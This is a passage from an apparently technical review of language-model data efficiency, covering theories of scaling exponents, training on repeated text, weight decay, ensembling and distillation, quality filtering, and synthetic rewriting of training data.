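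More generally, if skill k has a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), where a = 1 in the toy case, learning the first n skills leaves a loss proportional to n^−a. The number of skills learned from D examples grows as D^(1/(a+1)), so the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

By the last row of the table, the model has seen only 100 examples of skill 1,000 but 100 million examples of skill 1, which it learned from the first 165 or so training examples. A hand-picked set with 100 examples of each of the 1,000 skills would contain 100,000 examples, about 1,600 times fewer than the model has seen by that row. In this case, the model needs most of its data because some skills appear so rarely in the text. A better learner that needed 10 examples per skill instead of 100 would need a tenth as much data in every row, but its loss would fall with the same exponent. Xu and colleagues point out that rereading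 the corpus cannot supply skills that are missing from it.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks with 500 artificial tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to say whether three particular bits in a string had an odd or even sum. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce a power law, but not that it does so in language.

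The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on most tokens fell gradually as the models grew. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, though they concede that a continuous process may be the simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change the model's parameters, hoping that each group would correspond to a skill. Group size roughly followed a power law in rank, with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty is at least 0.2.

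The theory also predicts that the scaling law's exponent for data should be smaller than its exponent for model size. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, loss falls with model size as N^−a, and the data exponent is a/(a+1). The size exponent of 0.348 from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit implies a data exponent of 0.26, but they found 0.366. The gap is wider in the newer fit by Qin and colleagues, who found 0.435 where the theory predicts 0.22. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. It proposes a variant, the Domino model, in which the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n, making the exponents for model size and training time equal.

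### The dimension of the data

The main rival theory treats each text as a point in a space, without assuming that models learn separate skills. The intrinsic dimension of the data, d, is the number of independent ways texts can vary. The model makes predictions about a new text from the training examples closest to it, and halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many of them. If the prediction error shrinks in proportion to that distance, and the loss in proportion to the square of the error, then the reducible loss falls as D^(−2/d), where D is the amount of data. With d = 6, the exponent is 1/3, close to the fitted values, and cutting the reducible loss to a quarter takes 64 times as much data.

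Michaud and colleagues credit the original argument to Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) used the intrinsic dimension to derive a lower bound on the exponents. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the formula d = 2/α to estimate the dimension from published exponents, but warns that the results are good only to an order of magnitude. The formula gives a dimension of about 6 from Besiroglu and colleagues' size exponent, and 24 from the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia. Neither exponent tests the theory, because d can be chosen afterwards to fit either one.

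A stronger test would first measure the dimension of a text collection and then use it to predict the exponent. Researchers could also vary how often a skill appears while keeping the rest of the text the same. If the theory of quanta is right, the model should need about ten times as much text to learn a skill that is made ten times rarer, and changing the whole distribution of frequencies should change the exponent. If dimension determines the exponent, the exponent should stay the same as long as the dimension does. Repeating training runs from different random starting points would help show whether an apparently sudden improvement on one token is just noise.

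The evidence doesn't clearly favour either theory. The simplest form of the dimension theory uses the same d for model size and data, so the two exponents should be equal. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents are nearly equal, but the Domino model would also explain that, and Qin and colleagues' exponents are far apart. Lu and Zhang's invented facts behaved somewhat like quanta, since the model rarely learned them from eight exposures and usually did from 100. But recall rose gradually over that range, and isolated facts are the easiest case for a theory of separate units to explain.

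Both theories could also be right about different kinds of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both from a single model of how data points connect. In some conditions the data break up into separate subtasks whose sizes follow a power law, and in others the loss depends on how well the network can approximate one continuous distribution. The paper suggests that even when the subtasks are separate, networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel.

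### Specific documents and shared procedures

A fact helps with only a few questions, but a procedure such as long division applies to any number of cases. If models learn the procedure itself, they don't need an example of every case. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that models learn procedures, using two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more or less in training. They scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

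Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers, while different factual questions mostly relied on different documents. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Missing answers do not fully explain the low figures for reasoning, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found answers to individual steps in sampled documents that ranked outside the top 500.

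Many of the documents that influenced the models' answers to slope questions showed how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. Such documents were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. This suggests that the models had learned a method they could apply to new numbers, but had to learn facts one at a time.

The study has two main weaknesses. First, it covered only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining text, so it may have missed the most influential documents for a reasoning question. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant to the questions. Second, its method, influence functions, may be unreliable. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence functions under controlled conditions, notes that earlier work found their scores depended largely on surface structure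 and often missed the documents that state a fact. Questions in the same format might then appear to share documents even if they share no procedure. To check for this, Ruis and colleagues tried questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. They mostly found no such overlap, but concluded that formatting explained some of the effect. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) has since adapted the method to fine-tuning on harder mathematics and coding problems, scoring individual tokens as well as whole examples.

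Ruis and colleagues infer that pretraining text may not need to cover every case if it demonstrates procedures for a wide range of problems. Their results support this only within a single type of problem. Documents that helped models calculate slopes generally did not help them as much with arithmetic or equations, so each type of problem may still need its own examples.

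## Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Computing power for training grows much faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates from 2024 that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year and web text by about 3 percent. At those rates, a developer would have about 1,000 times as much compute after five years but only 16 percent more text, whereas the Chinchilla rule would require 32 times as much.

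Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for quality and allows for some repetition. If trends at the time continued, developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate. Specialised fields such as mathematics, and languages with little text online, reach the limit much sooner.

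A developer with spare compute and no new text can train on the same text again, train a larger model, or train several models. All of these help for a while.

### Repeating the text

An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. A single epoch leaves much unlearned, rare facts above all. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated how much fresh text a repeated text is worth. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs after the first, then

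effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

They found that R*, the constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value, is about 15. At that value, four epochs are worth as much as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text. The common rule that up to four epochs are nearly as good as new text comes from this result. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still describes repetition within that limit as "close to lossless".

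A model trained on the same text too many times overfits. It starts to memorise details of particular passages, which lowers its loss on the training text but raises it on new text. A rough calculation shows why this happens easily with a small corpus. Kim and colleagues' experiments use 200 million tokens, and a good model's loss on them is about 3.4 nats, or 4.9 bits, per token. The corpus therefore holds about a billion bits that general patterns don't predict. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 300 million parameters has room to memorise all of them.

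*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a model with 336 million parameters was trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss fell to a minimum of 4.89 after about five epochs, then climbed to 7.61 by epoch 32. Replacing some input tokens with random ones made memorising harder and reduced the rise by about a quarter.

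Muennighoff's formula can't represent this, because effective data only ever increases with repetition. Kim and colleagues point out that the team left out most of the runs that overfitted when fitting it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fully fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

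L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where P measures how badly a training recipe overfits. Each further epoch reduces the data term by less than the one before, but adds the same amount to the penalty. The loss is lowest where the two balance:

(1 + R)^(1+β) = βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N)

With β at about 0.37, a model twice as large should train for about 40% fewer epochs, while a corpus twice as large supports about 40% more. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They found that the penalty grows more than proportionally with R and with N/U, so a developer should stop sooner than this simple version implies.

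Their law leads to larger models and fewer epochs, which they tested with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget. Using the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, they trained a model with 700 million parameters for 10 epochs and got a loss of 3.02. Muennighoff's law led to 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, with a loss of 2.96. Their own law led to 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, with a loss of 2.88.

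Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team had borrowed from another team's training runs. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the single-epoch results from Muennighoff's team. Refitting them raised that figure to 99 percent and reversed the advice.

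### Stronger weight decay

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting the peculiarities of its data. The most common form in language models is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∂loss/∂θ − η × λ × θ(old)

Weight decay shrinks parameters toward zero at each training step, usually with a coefficient λ of 0.1. A parameter therefore keeps its value only if training on the data keeps restoring it. A pattern shared by many passages is reinforced constantly, while a detail from one passage is reinforced once per epoch and fades in between.

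Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million training tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, the lowest loss they reached by tuning the number of epochs and the model size was 3.75. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They then tuned weight decay separately for each model size. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, more than 30 times the usual setting, for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, even for models 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text. The losses followed a curve, with N in billions of parameters:

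L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. At 1.4 billion parameters, the curve is already within about 0.04 of that limit, so making the model larger would help little.

Strong weight decay also slows the learning of useful patterns. Lovelace and colleagues found that λ = 1.0 raised the loss at every compute budget when models were trained on the text only once. But it cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent, which in the simple formula above allows roughly 2.4 times as many epochs if nothing else changes. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting did better than the usual one once there was enough compute to train a 350-million-parameter model for about six epochs.

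Other settings chosen for single-epoch training are also wrong for repeated text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences per training step to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124, reached after 8 epochs, to 2.977, reached after 20. Smaller batches make each step noisier, which seems to hinder memorising, though with 16 sequences the model overfitted again. Cutting the documents into new training sequences each epoch and applying weight decay to the embeddings, among other changes, lowered the loss to 2.946 after 32 epochs. Min also found that the exact amount of weight decay mattered much less with the small batch.

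A model can also gain depth without gaining parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes models that run the same layers several times for each prediction. On repeated text, models with more loops matched the loss of larger models with tuned weight decay, with 2.2 times less compute.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in one sentence and 0.01 in another, and a second model does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 2.65. The average of their probabilities is 0.255 in both sentences, which gives a loss of 1.37. Averaging lowers the loss because the models make different mistakes, so averaging two identical models would not lower it.

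Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the data, then averaged their predictions. Three models together had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The remaining gain was roughly inversely proportional to the number of models, so an infinite ensemble would reach a loss of 3.34. Training each model for more epochs with less weight decay lowered that limit to 3.27. Each model then overfits more, but the models overfit differently, so averaging cancels much of the resulting error.

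Ensembles of larger models did better still. To compare the recipes, Kim and colleagues calculated a data-efficiency multiplier, which is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best result | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
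| Infinite ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | |
| Infinite ensemble of infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The figure in the last row is extrapolated from ensembles of at most five models, first to infinitely many models and then to models of infinite size. The multipliers for the models Kim and colleagues actually trained are smaller, at 2.09 for the best single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

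### Distilling the ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had such an ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained in the ordinary way. This method, called distillation, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over that single model.

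More surprisingly, a model can improve on its teacher even when the two are the same size. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text, a fresh model trained on a mixture of generated and original text reached about 3.43. All the information in the generated text came from the corpus or the training procedure. Theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li offers one possible explanation, which is that the student learns some features from its own random initialization and others from the teacher, much as an ensemble of two models would. Kim and colleagues stress that the original text must stay in the mixture, since models trained only on generated text can deteriorate.

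The improvements carried over to tests the team had not used for tuning. On average across three sets of science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble scored 9 percent better than the best model without the stronger weight decay, and the best distilled model scored about 7 percent better than an ordinary model of its size.

Kim and colleagues also applied the method to an already trained model, Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. They continued its training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained in the usual way on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. The team reports this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency.

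That comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage, because the full-data run used the original settings while the smaller runs used better ones. Training on 4 billion tokens with the original settings gave 30.6 percent. Using a smaller batch raised this to 34.5 percent, repeating the text then raised it to 35.8, and ensembling raised it to 40.6. Only about half of the 10-point gain came from ensembling, and the smaller batch might have improved the full-data run too. Stronger weight decay did not help here.

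### Slowrun and q0

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public competition in which entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The least restricted track allows up to 64 high-end chips for a week, about 100,000 times the compute of a single pass by a small model. That track opened in February 2026 with a single model that had a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264 the next day, and by 23 April the record was 3.001.

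In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reduced the loss to 2.987 using a three-step method that trains a large ensemble with little compute.

The method begins by taking many models from each training run. The learning rate starts high, falls over two epochs, and then jumps back up. Just before each jump, the program saves a snapshot of the model. The falling rate lets the model settle on a good set of parameters, and the jump moves it away so it can find another. Each new snapshot takes only two more epochs because it builds on all the earlier training.

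Each snapshot after the first eight is trained to match the previous snapshot's probabilities as well as to predict the true next token. Mandal and colleagues call this chain distillation. If the text says "stove", the ordinary loss treats "hob" and "roof" as equally wrong, but the previous snapshot's probabilities show that "hob" was a reasonable guess. In the 256-epoch version, removing chain distillation raised the loss from 3.003 to 3.028.

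Finally, the method uses about 132,000 tokens kept out of training to learn each snapshot's weight in the average. When Mandal and colleagues limited the ensemble to eight snapshots, only two of those selected were among the eight best individually. The other six were worse overall but corrected mistakes that the rest shared.

With a model of 1.8 billion parameters, q0 needed about 56 epochs to match an ordinary ensemble that used 256. Its largest experiment used 960 epochs in total across five training runs and reached a loss of 2.987. Mandal and colleagues report a data-efficiency multiplier of 12.9 for that experiment, based on a comparison with nanochat models trained on different amounts of text. Nanochat's best losses were 3.003 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.967 with 1.4 billion, so it would need about 1.29 billion tokens to match q0's loss, or 12.9 times the 100 million that q0 used.

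The same curve gives multipliers for simpler training runs that Mandal and colleagues report.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nanochat reference | 4.732 | 1 |
| One q0-sized model, one ordinary epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One q0-sized model, four ordinary epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Ensemble of eight models, 256 epochs in total | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 epochs | 3.003 | 12.0 |
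| q0, 960 epochs | 2.987 | 12.9 |

The reference curve is easy to beat at this scale, since one ordinary model scores 4.0 after four epochs. Kim and colleagues' standard recipe already repeats the text and uses the best model size, so their 5.17 is not comparable with q0's 12.9. The new steps in q0 account for the rise from 10.0 to 12.9, and the rest comes from the architecture, repetition, regularisation and ordinary ensembling. On three question-answering tests, the largest q0 run beat the ordinary ensemble by 0.8 to 2.3 points, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.3 points. The 256-epoch version does best when it averages all 128 of its snapshots. Each prediction then takes 128 times as much compute, although a smaller selection keeps most of the gain. Mandal and colleagues did not distil the q0 ensemble into one model.

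### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and learns to predict them from the words on both sides. It hides different tokens in each epoch, so the same passage gives it a new set of tokens to predict each time. *Diffusion Language Models Are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu et al., 2025) found that these models overtake ordinary next-token models when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. This suggested that next-token prediction itself was wasting data.

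Xu and colleagues reproduced the result, but found that strong weight decay removed most of the diffusion model's advantage. With 100 million tokens, 257 million parameters and the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the next-token model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the model's true loss, so the next-token model's small lead may not be real. The results were also close at two other model sizes. Most of the earlier advantage therefore came from comparing diffusion models with next-token models that were overfitting. Xu and colleagues tuned weight decay only for the next-token model and used the same value for the diffusion model, so a diffusion model tuned separately might still do better.

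Hiding tokens has some value of its own. Xu and colleagues added a masked-input objective to ordinary training, and it lowered the loss at every model size and helped the larger models most. The benefit was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. They also found a benefit on program code, without retuning.

### Whether the gains last at larger scale

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve of the form A/D^α + E to each recipe's estimated best losses. The three curves had almost the same exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, and nearly the same floor. If α and E are equal, two recipes reach the same loss when

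D₁/D₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the amount of data, so the multiplier would stay constant at any scale. But a frontier corpus is about 100,000 times larger than 200 million tokens, and each curve is fitted to four points, most of which are extrapolations.

The experiments also use models that are very large relative to their data. Kim and colleagues' largest model has one token for every seven parameters, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model has about 40 tokens for every parameter. At Kim's ratio, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have about 210 trillion parameters. Overfitting is a much smaller problem for today's models, so methods that prevent it are less useful for them.

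Qin and colleagues found that repetition itself becomes less valuable with scale. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion unique tokens, and let Muennighoff's constant R* vary with the size of the model and the corpus. R* is the most that unlimited repetition can add, as a multiple of the original text. Their fitted constants give these values:

| Parameters | Unique tokens | Most that repetition can add |
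|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 200 million | 22 times the corpus |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 times |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 2.1 times |
| 70 billion | 10 trillion | 0.25 times |

In this law, R* depends almost entirely on the size of the corpus, because the effect of model size nearly cancels out. Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text, and that larger models and corpora call for fewer epochs.

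Min's extrapolation to the same case, 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, is very different, with the loss falling for about 214 epochs. Training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 chips because the small batches that work best have to run one after another. Larger batches would shorten the training but raise the final loss.

Both extrapolations go far beyond the experiments behind them, and Min calls hers illustrative. Part of the difference may come from the training settings. Qin and colleagues always used 512 sequences per step, the size that made Min's models overfit early, so they probably underestimate what repetition can do. Min counts an epoch as useful until the loss is within 0.001 of its minimum, so the last hundred epochs might lower the loss very little. Kim's constant multiplier could hold even if Qin and colleagues are right about repetition, because Kim compares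 recipes that all repeat the text.

A direct test would be to train on, say, 100 billion and then a trillion unique tokens, and tune batch size and weight decay for repetition at each scale. None of these studies comes close to that, so the case for large savings at the frontier is still an extrapolation.

### How this relates to the scaling-law limit

The Chinchilla formula implies that even an infinitely large model can reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 6 to 13 compared with a compute-optimal one. That limit assumes a single model that sees each token once. The methods here drop both assumptions, so they can exceed it. But multiplying their savings by the saving from model size would count some of the same saving twice. Kim and colleagues' standard recipe already uses models far larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and the gain from tuned weight decay comes largely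 from making that extra size useful.

Xu and colleagues found that the penalty for having less text grows with model size, so the formula's plain sum, which Videau and colleagues also question, fits poorly when text is scarce. An exact limit derived from the formula is therefore doubtful in this setting.

Kim and colleagues' recipes lower the curve of loss against amount of text without making it steeper. With an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24, halving the part of the loss that more text can remove still takes 18 to 20 times as much text, whichever recipe a developer uses. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule, the text they need doubles every year. A 5.17-fold saving in text would offset a little over two years of that growth.

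## Selecting, rewriting and generating training data

The methods in the previous section get more out of a fixed set of text by changing how models train on it. Developers can also change the training data itself by selecting the most useful part of the text they have, using a model to rewrite it, or generating sequences that contain no human writing.

### Quality filters

Much of the web is advertising, boilerplate and spam. Developers can't read trillions of words, so they score every page with a small program called a quality filter and train models only on the pages that score well.

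*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared filters by training on different selections of text while keeping the model, the training settings and the number of training tokens the same. All the text came from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages. Earlier comparisons often changed the model or the settings along with the text, which made it hard to tell what had caused an improvement.

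Their best filter was one of the simplest. It assigns a vector to each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages the vectors on a page to get x, and computes

score = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x))

Training sets the vectors and the weights w so that good examples score close to 1 and bad ones close to 0. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples were synthetic instructions with answers, from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection, and top-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The bad examples were random web pages. A high score therefore means a page reads like a clear answer to a question.

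Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens each, and the models' MMLU scores ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the details of the filter used to select the text. Human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training text. Li and colleagues then trained a model of the same size on 2.6 trillion tokens from their best collection, and it scored 64 percent. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much training compute, though the two models differ in more than their data.

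*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier on those ratings to filter the whole FineWeb collection. A model trained on the resulting text, FineWeb-Edu, needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the MMLU score of one trained on Matrix, another open collection.

Which filter selects better text depends on the test. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from each collection. FineWeb-Edu did better on exam-style tests such as MMLU, and the DataComp-LM collection did better on two tests of common sense. A mixture of the two with 60 percent FineWeb-Edu nearly matched FineWeb-Edu alone on the exam-style tests.

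Later work has reduced the computation that filters need and chosen their training examples more carefully. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a language-model classifier takes about 6,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, while a simpler classifier based on word vectors runs without such chips. Li and colleagues needed about 7,300 hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens, so even the language-model filter takes less computation than one modest training run. *MiniCPM4* (2025) starts with examples that improve a language model trained on them, then repeatedly retrains the filter on its own classifications, which could reinforce the filter's mistakes.

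Filtering can make examples of rare skills more frequent in the training text, so a model sees enough of them after fewer training tokens. But filtering also discards text. The DataComp-LM collection has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 percent of the pool it was filtered from. A developer who filters more strictly runs out of text sooner, and then has to repeat or rewrite what is left.

### Rewriting a small corpus

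A model usually needs to see a fact many times to learn it, but a specialised document may contain each fact only once. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewriting can provide the missing repetition. They tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. They then tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it access to the texts.

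Llama answered 39.5 percent of the questions correctly before any extra training, and training it on the books themselves lowered the score. Training on paraphrases of the books worked better, but each new batch improved the score less than the one before, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

A more structured method, EntiGraph, kept improving for longer. GPT-4 listed the people, places and concepts in each book, then wrote about how they were related in that book, taking two or three at a time. Training on the resulting 455 million tokens, 350 times as much text as the originals, raised the score to 56.2 percent. The original Llama scored 60.4 percent when it could look up passages while answering, so training on the generated text achieved about 80 percent of the gain from looking up passages.

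Yang, Band and colleagues argue that this kind of rewriting rearranges knowledge without adding any. If a book links A to B on one page and B to C on another, a model may learn both links but not the relation between A and C. A passage about A and C makes it explicit. The team's toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a book mentions 1,000 entities and links each one to two others on average, at random. It states only 0.2 percent of the possible links. The share of pairs that chains of links connect is

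(1 − ρ)², where ρ = e^(2(ρ − 1))

The smaller solution is ρ ≈ 0.20, so about 63 percent of the pairs are connected. The other 37 percent can't be deduced from the book, however often a model rewrites it.

However, some of what GPT-4 wrote in the experiment may have come from its own training rather than from the books. It answered 51.3 percent of the questions without the books, far more than Llama did.

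### Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, did without the stronger model. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert every document in the corpus into a vector, and pair documents whose vectors are similar. A pair might be a paper about a neural network and a program that implements it.
2. Take a model already pretrained on the corpus and train it to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
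3. Give this model, the synthesizer, documents picked at random from the corpus, and have it write a new related document for each. Then train a fresh model on the real and synthetic documents together.

The synthesizer's outputs are often more than paraphrases. For example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and coffee beans from a forum post asking about coffee houses in San Diego.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters. In the smaller experiment, every model trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline trained on 10 billion real tokens repeated 20 times, the standard approach when text is scarce. The second model trained on 75 billion synthetic tokens once and the same real text 12.5 times. A third trained on 200 billion real tokens without repeats, to show what unlimited text would achieve.

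| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
| Unique real tokens | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Average accuracy on six question sets, repetition only | 47.66% | 55.35% |
| Gain from synthetic documents | 2.32 points | 0.84 points |
| Gain from much more real text | 5.54 points | 1.73 points |
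| Share of that gain achieved | 42% | 48% |

In the larger experiment, the model with more real text had only 482 billion unique tokens to train on, about ten times as many as the baseline. The team used the DataComp-LM collection, which shrinks from about 4 trillion tokens to 769 billion when duplicates are removed, and also removed long documents.

If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of unique text, 42 percent of the gain from 20 times as much text is the gain expected from 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much. This may be an overestimate. In a separate test, training twice on 200 billion tokens worked nearly as well as training once on 400 billion, so the last doubling of unique text seems to add almost nothing. Leaving out that doubling lowers the estimate to about 2.6 times.

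The gain in predicting new text also held up less well than the gain in accuracy. On held-out web pages, synthetic documents gave about half the improvement that more real text did in the smaller experiment, but only about a sixth in the larger one. The team used the same training settings throughout, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain against a baseline tuned for repeated data, with stronger weight decay or smaller batches.

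The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to train and run the synthesizer. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tests a different rewriting method and does count such compute. Its rewriting model has only a billion parameters, so the extra compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the main model grows. In models with 1.1 billion parameters, the method's advantage over repeating data remained after fine-tuning.

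### Where the extra signal comes from

The synthesizer learned only from the corpus, so it had no other source of facts about the world. It did learn from something that ordinary pretraining ignores, which is how documents relate to one another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe this with a hidden concept c that two related documents, d₁ and d₂, share:

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁), summed over all concepts c

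To write d₂, the synthesizer has to infer the concept behind d₁ and express it in another way. A model trained on the synthesizer's documents also learns what the synthesizer learned by doing this.

Calculations on a corpus cannot add information about the world that the corpus lacks. But a model of limited size, trained for a limited time, learns only part of what its text contains, and rewriting the text can help it learn more. This explanation fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a model can outperform a teacher of its own size.

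Text from a stronger teacher model is different because it can pass on information from the much larger corpus the teacher was trained on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which text from a teacher was up to seven times as effective as real text, but the student's progress soon levelled off near the teacher's performance. The sevenfold figure also excludes the data used to train the teacher. Filters can benefit from a stronger model too, though to a lesser extent. FineWeb-Edu, for example, relies on Llama's ratings.

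Rewriting also introduces mistakes. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7 percent in the larger one, compared with 1.8 percent of real documents.

### Training on patterns before language

Some of what a model learns from text is general, such as how to copy a pattern or keep track of something mentioned much earlier. A model might learn these skills more efficiently from sequences that contain no words. Researchers have tested this by adding a stage called pre-pretraining before ordinary pretraining. Some use formal languages such as k-Dyck, which has k types of bracket and requires every opening bracket to be closed eventually.

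*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates training data from grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random parameters updates each cell based on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Every training sequence uses a new network, so the language model can predict later grids well only by inferring the rule from earlier ones. To keep the sequences fairly complex, the team discarded any that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size.

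Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters were first trained on 164 million tokens of these grids, then on ordinary text. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 98 billion tokens of text, needed 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the grids, to match the final loss of a model trained only on the text. Its own final loss was about 0.06 lower, which corresponds to about 6 percent lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). Gains on reasoning tests varied. On a set of school mathematics problems, a smaller model solved 37.9 percent within 32 attempts, compared with 36.6 percent without the grids.

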